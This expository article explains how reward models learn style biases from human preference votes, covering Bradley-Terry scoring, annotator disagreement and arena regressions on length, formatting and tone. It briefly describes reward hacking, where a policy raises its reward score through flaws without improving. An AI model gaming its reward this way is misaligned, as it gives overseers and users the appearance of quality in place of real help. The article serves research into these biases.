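# Style bias in reward models trained from human feedback

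## How human comparisons become a reward

A reward model scores a language model's responses in place of human judges. Developers fit it to human comparisons, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn systems that merely continue text into assistants such as ChatGPT.

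Style bias can arise in this process because people's choices depend partly on a response's style, including its length, bold type, lists, confidence, and how warmly it agrees with them. A reward model fitted to those choices can learn to reward these features regardless of the response's content, and a language model trained on its scores then overuses those features.

Training with human comparisons predates chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily put into a formula, such as a backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Most later work follows the recipe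 of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps: fine-tune a language model on good example responses, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and train the language model against the reward model. Developers have since added other stages, chiefly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and language models now supply some of the comparisons. Developers still use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for much of what no program can check, a good deal of which is style.

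### From a comparison to a score

Lambert shows two responses to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list of things to do tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a one-line rule, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

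A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response the labeller chose. The label doesn't record why. A labeller who chose the longer response may have valued its extra advice, its headings, or the impression of effort that length gives. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. An early one at Anthropic offered eight grades of preference between the two responses, but training there, as elsewhere, used only which response the labeller chose.

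The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number, the score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

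Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training then consists of adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it incurs a loss of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

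and the training procedure lowers the average of this over all pairs. Some values give a feel for the scale (logarithms here and below are natural).

| Score gap | Chance that a person picks the higher-scoring response | Loss if the person does | Loss if the person does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
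| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is much larger for a confident wrong prediction than for a hesitant one. If 60 people out of 100 choose the formatted advice on sleep, the average loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41, where the formula predicts a 60% win rate. A larger gap would reduce the loss on those 60 choices but increase it by more on the other 40.

The score therefore predicts how people will vote. Doubling the gap between two responses' scores makes the formula predict a more lopsided vote, but it need not mean that the higher-scoring response is better by twice as much. The score also has no natural zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 3 for a poem therefore can't be compared with a score of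 3 for an answer to a tax question, because only differences between responses to the same prompt carry information.

Each pair of responses typically gets a handful of votes, and often only one. The reward model therefore has to pool information across thousands of prompts, which it can only do through features the responses share. A great many responses have headings, for example, but very few contain correct advice about caffeine.

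### Training a policy against the score

The language model under training is the policy, written π. It starts as a copy of an already fine-tuned model, π₀. Developers train it to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

over prompts x and the policy's own responses y. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another: here it is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The constant β sets the price of moving.

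Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, since the scores may mean little for other responses. Without a limit like this, a policy is prone to reward hacking, in which its score rises through flaws in the reward while its responses get no better at the intended task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "overoptimisation" for the stage at which further gains in score start to hurt performance on the real objective.

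Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) set the penalty constant at 0.04 in the standard runs of *A Long Way to Go*. With that constant, a response that the policy has made a thousand times more likely than it was originally incurs a penalty of 0.04 × log 1000, or about 0.28 points. If headings alone added 0.41 points, the difference that corresponds to a 60% win rate, they would more than offset that penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in the direction the reward favors.

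A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. This requires no further training. A larger n selects more strongly for high reward, and researchers usually give the resulting distance from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true distance can be quite different.

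Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. It uses the same loss as above but replaces the score with β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Training on the preference pairs then makes the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, so whatever the pairs favour passes directly to the policy.

### Style, substance and spurious features

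Style is how a response presents its content, through length, formatting, wording, tone and expressed confidence. Substance is what it says, and whether that is correct, relevant, complete and useful. The two responses about sleep differ in both. The long one has headings and lists, but it also has advice that the short one lacks, on dimming the lights, morning daylight and what to do when lying awake. A vote for the long one is therefore evidence about its style and substance combined.

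Even when two responses have the same content, a difference in format can be a difference in substance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two responses about the benefits of regular exercise. One names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a single sentence, and the other puts the same three benefits in a numbered list. The numbers are decoration here, because three items are easy to follow in a sentence. Numbering the twelve steps of a bread recipe also adds no information, but it helps a cook who has looked away find the place again. This makes the recipe more useful, and usefulness is part of substance. A list may make an argument worse, since it can drop the "because" and "unless" that connect the steps.

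This is why not every effect of style on a reward should be called a bias. Lambert regards style as a large part of what preference training is for, and it would be odd to ask people which response they prefer and then discard all their preferences about tone.

A reward model is flawed if it relies on a spurious feature, which is one that predicts the preference label in the data but does not itself make a response better. *ODIN* (2024), a paper on length bias, describes the resulting rewards as following patterns that are easy to identify but do not represent quality. Stylistic and spurious features overlap only in part. Numbered steps in a recipe are stylistic but not spurious, and vagueness, which Bharadwaj and colleagues study alongside length, lists, jargon and flattery, is a defect in content as much as in style. Length is harder to classify because, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge,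 a longer response may be more informative, so length can predict the label because of the added information.

The natural test is to change one feature of a response, keep the rest the same, and ask whether the response has improved. Researchers call the two versions a counterfactual pair. These pairs are hard to write because it is difficult to change only one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a needlessly wordy response on exercise mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol, none of which is in the short version. Readers would disagree about whether these additions are padding or information.

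### What people mean by noise

Suppose a formatted response wins 60 votes out of 100 against a plain one with the same content. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of 0.41. At least three different things could explain the 60–40 split, and papers on reward models have sometimes called all of them noise.

Random label error, or label noise in the strict sense, occurs when people misread, click the wrong button, or choose at random because the responses seem equal. If formatted responses win 60% of 100 votes, their true win rate could plausibly lie between 50% and 70%, so the apparent preference for formatting may be luck. More data reduces this uncertainty, and with 10,000 votes the range shrinks to between 59% and 61%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a version of this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their setup, every pair of responses in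 a set is compared once, with Bradley–Terry noise in each label, and each response is scored by the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the set grows, the top scorer's expected shortfall from the truly best response goes to zero. The proof assumes that one true reward lies behind all the labels and that errors are independent.

Carelessness at a constant rate slightly distorts the results, and collecting more votes does not correct this. Christiano and colleagues built into their model a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Random answers at that rate turn a 73% preference into 71% and shrink a reward gap of 1 to 0.89, but they do not change the order of the responses.

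The assumption that each response has one true reward fails when people have stable differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response has 356 words and lists factors to consider, while the other has 53 words. A reader who wants to think the matter through and a reader who wants a quick steer will consistently disagree about which is better, and neither is making a mistake. If 60 people in 100 always prefer the formatted response and 40 never do, the expected vote count and the reward gap of 0.41 are the same as if each person chose it 60% of the time. More votes of the same kind only measure the split more precisely. To serve both groups, a developer needs to know which kind of reader is asking, but a single score per response can't vary with the reader.

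The third possibility is that labellers share a slight bias towards a surface feature. In this case, when two responses are equal in content, each labeller picks the one that looks more thorough about six times in ten. Averaging does not cancel these errors because they all favour the same kind of response, and 10,000 votes establish the bias as firmly as they would a real difference in quality. Lambert notes that developers often wouldn't think to cover such habits in their instructions to labellers.

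When labellers share a bias, a developer needs different data or a correction to counter it. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, tried to limit the influence of length on their labellers' judgements by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). They still had to adjust for length when they tallied the labellers' preferences.

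## How far annotators agree about style

From one vote on a pair of responses, researchers can't tell whether the labeller made a mistake, has unusual taste, or shares a habit with most other people. When several people judge the same pair, researchers can at least count how often they disagree. Zhang and colleagues did this for two public datasets, using individual votes that the datasets' creators had previously released only in combined form. In MultiPref, 189 annotators compared 10,000 pairs of responses, with four people judging each pair. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 crowdworkers judged 12,000 pairs, with three to five people per pair. They rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues used the difference between the two responses' ratings as the preference.

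Agreement between annotators was low, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Kappa is 0 when people match only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always match, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. As a rough guide, in a two-way choice where guessers would match half the time, these values would mean matching on about 63% and 69% of pairs.

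Researchers called a pair's preferences diverging if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

Many disagreements are mild, with one annotator seeing a tie where another sees a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were of this kind. Their overall agreement was moderate (0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two people). When two annotators both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the researchers had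 first dropped a sixth annotator who agreed least with the rest.

People also judge the same pair differently at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbot users like answers that draw on their personal details, had ten participants judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. The sample is tiny, and the pairs differed in their use of memory rather than in style. Still, if judgments of style vary in the same way, this probably explains some of the disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues' annotators judged each pair only once, so their data can't separate inconsistent judgments from lasting differences in taste.

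*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a spectrum of answers. Some reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked, and some reflect no preference. Many people have presumably never considered whether a comparison of two soups should have headings, but they will still choose one version if an interface requires a choice.

### What people split over

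To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they could apply the list consistently, and agreed moderately well (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). A pair could have several causes, so the shares below overlap.

| Cause | What the responses differ in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
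|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use and arrangement of lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Literary qualities, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Technical depth and assumed knowledge | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | Reading of an ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

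The other four causes concern refusals and matter mostly in MultiPref.

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for the difference between Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot. The first response compares them in a numbered list that includes spiciness, broth ingredients and dipping sauces. The second describes each city's hot pot under its own heading. Someone deciding which to order might want the two spice levels side by side, while someone who knows neither dish might want a description of each before comparing them. Both arrangements are sensible, and nothing in the prompt shows which is better.

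Labellers as a group tend to favour longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. The same votes can therefore reflect both a shared preference for length and real differences in taste.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and ambiguous prompts rather than from annotators' mistakes. The hand-coded samples are too small to give precise shares. With 100 pairs, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so the two datasets may not differ on verbosity at all. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves, and only to pairs on which people disagreed. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a difference in length within a disputed pair doesn't establish that length caused the dispute. Counting votes also can't establish whether the numbered list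 or the headings made the better answer, because there is no standard other than the votes to judge by.

### What training does with a split vote

Developers usually reduce the votes on a pair to one label before training. Under majority voting, a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

Some researchers go further and remove the disagreement from the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia prepared a dataset of about 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators voted on each pair, using a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three votes that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. For example, if five people voted −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2, the researchers would keep only the three positive votes.

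Weighted kappa is 0.89 among the votes left after filtering. It is 0.88 for an earlier version of HelpSteer2 that was filtered similarly, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.389 on unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings. The 0.88 and 0.389 come from different rating tasks, and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control. Still, choosing votes because they agree is bound to raise agreement. Wang and colleagues say they dropped the most disputed pairs because the task may have been too subjective or annotators may have overlooked something important, so the filter removes differences of taste along with mistakes.

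Zhang and colleagues tested what a reward model learns from combined labels by training models on each dataset and scoring 500 held-out pairs. One type of model predicts the helpfulness rating from 1 to 5. On HelpSteer2 pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The average difference was 1.34 points on pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Some difference is unavoidable in all three groups because the calculation always subtracts the lower score from the higher one. A policy trained on these scores would get almost as much reward for choosing a side when people are deeply divided as when they agree.

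Training a Bradley–Terry model on all the votes made the reward gaps smaller for all kinds of pairs without making divided pairs easier to pick out, although in principle the model should learn a small gap for divided pairs. Language models acting as judges also failed to distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge given a standard prompt named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of its agreed pairs, compared with 43% of the pairs that people considered ties.

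Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution. Each response gets a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much people differ about it. The difference between two responses' rewards then follows a normal distribution:

r(A) − r(B) ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar responses similarly. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted share of each answer matches the annotators' votes.

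Suppose two pairs both have a mean difference of zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the formula predicts that 79% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, half of them in each direction. A model with a single score per response would treat the two pairs identically.

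To see whether this helps, the researchers measured how well each model identified pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged. They used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one; guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.46, and the distributional model scored 0.62. Both predicted individual preferences correctly about 66% of the time, so the distributional model detected disagreement better without losing accuracy. It is still a weak detector, but it could help a developer set aside disputed pairs or reduce their influence.

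A label that names one winner also hides cases where people would have accepted either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to prompts on local and cultural questions. Three people judged each prompt, and for 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would give about 80%. The study is better evidence that people find many responses acceptable than that their disagreements follow cultural lines.

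### Judging content by its style

Differences of taste are hard to call mistakes, but researchers can check factual errors independently of taste. Two experiments from 2023 used such errors to test whether style affects how people judge content.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked factual errors in the responses and were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding responses in which the model refused to answer.

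| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed the content, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That would explain why cautious responses contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers marked more in them.

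In a related test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a response under a prompt it hadn't been written for. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although its facts had not changed. An overall impression of a response seems to affect judgements that should be independent of it.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared how length and correctness affect annotators' judgments. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions in versions of about 100 and 50 words, some correct and some with deliberate errors, and edited the results by hand. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. They collected votes from 377 crowdworkers and from 20 "experts", people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and turned the votes into Elo ratings.

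Crowdworkers' judgements gave the long answers with major errors an Elo rating of 1025 and the short correct answers 970, which means the long, wrong answer would win about 58% of the time. The experts' judgements reversed the order, at 892 and 1029, giving the short correct answer about a 69% chance of winning. Agreement between the two groups was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08, although the experts judged only 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji point out that the requested criteria included the level of detail, so some preference for longer answers was to be expected. Preferring the longer answer is still an error of judgement when the extra detail is false.

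Both experiments used models that are now old, so their error rates don't apply to current models. But the weakness the experiments found was in the readers, who still need more effort to check a fluent, confident answer than to read it.

### Creative writing, where correctness is equal

Researchers can use stories and poems to study taste largely apart from factual accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese after removing responses with factual, grammatical or other objective faults. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored texts for creativity and style. The set includes only pairs for which at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point on a 0-to-3 scale.

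Four conventional reward models picked the annotators' choice only 52.7% of the time on average, close to guessing. The best of three models that write out their reasoning before judging reached 81.8% in English, so the annotators' choices follow a pattern that a model can learn. The average for the conventional models may be unreliable, because the English results listed for two of them are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The control for length was also loose, since the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. Because the researchers selected pairs for agreement, the set doesn't measure how often people agree about creative writing in general.

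For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked several AI models and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing, to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Agreement on writing quality was higher among the trained readers (kappa = 0.41) than among the general readers (kappa = 0.08).

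The two groups also preferred opposite texts when the AI models worked from ordinary prompts. Trained readers favoured the human passages by nearly eight to one, while general readers favoured the AI passages, with odds of 1.82 to 1. After the researchers further trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages. The trained readers had evidently objected to something in the prose that this extra training removed, and Chakrabarty and colleagues trace part of the objection to clichés.

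The general readers' results show that annotators can share a bias even when their agreement is low. If every reader independently picks the AI passage six times in ten, any two readers will agree only as often as chance predicts, and kappa will be zero. Averaging their choices won't remove the shared preference for the AI passage.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar divide when they combined five earlier datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They fitted a model for each reader that predicts preferences from 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two groups according to which features mattered most. The preferences of one group, mostly lay readers, depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while those of the other, mostly critics and professional writers, depended more on themes, rhythm and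 emotional tone. Literature students were divided between the two. Critics and lay readers had judged different collections of stories, so some of this pattern may come from differences between the stories.

Hiring MFA graduates to compare stories would produce a different reward model from hiring the general public. The graduates would agree with each other more often, but that may be because they learned the same conventions in similar writing programmes, so their agreement doesn't prove that a reader who prefers the other story is wrong.

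## What the votes reward

Most preference pairs have only one vote, but a large collection of pairs can still show which features voters tend to prefer. The largest public collections come from arenas, websites where a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), uses the votes to rank models, and researchers have also trained reward models on them.

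Win counts alone can mislead. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, voters may like length, or the strongest models may happen to write the longest responses. Analysts use regression to try to separate these explanations.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

An arena ranks models by giving each one a strength, β, and applying the Bradley–Terry model to those strengths. To account for style, analysts add a term for each feature they measure:

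P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here Δ₁ might be the difference in length between the two responses and Δ₂ the difference in their amount of bold text. Each γ is the weight voters appear to give the corresponding feature.

The analyst measures the features in both responses and subtracts one set of values from the other. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation across all votes puts words, headings and emoji on a common scale. The analyst then fits β and γ to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, using the same kind of loss that trains a reward model. This can separate a model's strength from its style because a model's style varies between answers. For example, a model that usually writes at length sometimes gives a short answer, and votes on its short answers help show how well it does without the extra length.

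The fitted β values rank the models as if their responses had matched on every measured feature. The γ values are easiest to read as changes in the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^γ, so a γ of 0.174 raises them by 19%. For two evenly matched responses, this changes the odds from 1 to 1.19 and the win rate from 50% to 1.19/2.19, or 54%. An 80% chance of winning would rise to about 83%.

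This method began as a correction for AI judges. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. The researchers fitted a regression with terms for the model, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero to predict the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the win rates were 52% for the detailed responses and 42% for the concise ones. The benchmark's rank correlation with Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement was fairly weak with only 38 models (p = 0.07).

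*Does style matter?* (2024), by Arena's operator LMSYS, controlled for style in human votes by adding length, lists, headings and bold text to the ranking model. It measured each difference as a share of the two responses' total, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much bigger gap than 500 against 520. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, which corresponds to a 56% win rate for a response one standard deviation longer. The three formatting coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because lists tend to appear in longer responses and their coefficient then included part of the effect of length. With all four features included, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

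### Bold text and varied vocabulary

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, excluding ties. The votes came from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise with a difference of one standard deviation in each feature. Every column accounts for which models wrote the responses.

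| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every language measure was available. The figure for bold text is smaller in that column, but the change in votes doesn't explain the difference, because the figure was +20.4% on those same votes before the researchers accounted for length and language.

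Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features occur together. A long response usually has more headings, lists and bold text, so the estimate for a feature fitted alone includes some of the effect of the others. The figure for lists falls from 16.8% to almost nothing. Voters may still care about lists, because the regression can't precisely separate the effects of features that occur together.

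Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens. Unlike a count over the whole response, it is nearly unrelated to length. Its association with winning persisted when Zilinskas and colleagues removed common function words or capitalised words. They avoid calling it richness of vocabulary because responses with more specific content may also use more varied words.

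Differences between models also explain much of the raw pattern. Without the β terms, the joint estimates would be +29.1% for bold text and +32.3% for vocabulary variety. Models that win often tend to use more of both, perhaps because voters like these features or because the models are better in other ways.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the joint analysis, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. The association for vocabulary variety changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%. People may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of each model's responses. But they chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

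These effects are small for any one vote. An 11% rise in the odds of winning raises a 50% win rate to 53%. They matter more for a ranking because a model's habits recur across thousands of votes. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Tone also correlates with winning. Arena's April 2025 analysis, *Sentiment Control*, used a language model to sort responses into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people had asked the chatbot to insult them. Unlike the regression coefficients, these win rates don't account for which models wrote the responses.

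### Average tastes and individual tastes

A regression with one weight per feature describes an average voter. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, also estimated how much voters differ from that average. They used 128,317 English-language Arena votes on 105 models and held out a tenth of the votes for testing. The votes date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, so the models are well behind current ones.

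The model assumes that each person's weight for a feature comes from a bell curve, and the fit estimates the curve's centre and spread. The fit treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so it has to infer the spread indirectly. If everyone liked tables equally, adding one would change the odds by the same factor whatever else the responses contained. If tastes are divided, the effect of a table depends on the rest of the comparison, and the fit infers the spread from this pattern. Votes that both responses are bad provide further information.

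The average weight for tables is 0.16, so a voter with average tastes prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one σ(0.16), or 54%, of the time. But the weight varies widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so 42% of people have a negative weight and prefer the response without the table. Emoji are similarly divisive, and 46% of people dislike them. People agree more about length. A voter with average tastes prefers a response that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time, and only 9% of people prefer shorter responses.

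To estimate how much knowing individual tastes would help, Fradkin and colleagues simulated a system that chooses among ten models' responses. When the system had only the prompt, its choice beat the best single model's response 54% of the time. When it also had information about the user's tastes, the rate was 65%. Both figures are predictions from the fitted preferences and haven't been confirmed with new votes. They also depend on a person's tastes staying the same from one prompt to the next, which the data can't establish.

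Accuracy mattered more than any feature of style. The researchers had a language model score each response's accuracy from 0 to 10, and an average voter preferred a response scored 7 to an otherwise similar one scored 3 in 73% of comparisons. Differences higher on the scale mattered less. A response scored 10 beat one scored 7 only 57% of the time, while a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one won 60% of the time. A policy trained on such votes could therefore gain more from writing longer responses than from correcting a minor error.

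Some voters may have missed the errors, as annotators did in the experiments with assertive responses. The accuracy scores are also imperfect. A second AI judge put responses in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as the first 81% of the time, but agreed on fewer than half of the responses the first had put in the middle band.

### Finding features without a list

All these analyses measure features that researchers chose in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find features in the data instead. They applied it to seven preference datasets after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

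Their method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference for each dataset and describes each pair using about four of them. A language model reads five pairs in which one kind of difference is especially strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to other pairs, and the researchers drop it if the results don't match the autoencoder's. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how each kind of difference relates to the votes after controlling for length.

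Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, raised the predicted win rate on Arena by 19 percentage points. The effect of bold text on Compar:IA was much smaller, a 19% rise in the odds of winning, which is about four percentage points in an even contest. But the Arena figure treats several kinds of formatting as one feature and doesn't account for which model wrote each response, so it includes other advantages of models that format heavily.

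Refusals had the largest effect they found on Arena, lowering the predicted win rate by 31 points. Many of these were correct refusals of harmful requests, and voters preferred the response that complied. The researchers trained one reward model on the original votes and others after reversing the label on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Reversing labels raised accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change measurably. Refusing is substance rather than style, but the experiment shows how a pattern in a fairly small group of votes can affect a reward model's scores.

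Preferences also varied between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate in a collection of Reddit comments and on Arena, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Arena voters liked an informal tone, while annotators for PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, strongly disliked it. Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model, which learns a mixture of these preferences unless it can recognise the setting.

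A feature can also predict votes for reasons specific to the prompts. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The annotators were right to mark it down, but a reward model might learn to penalise the topic even when someone asks about it.

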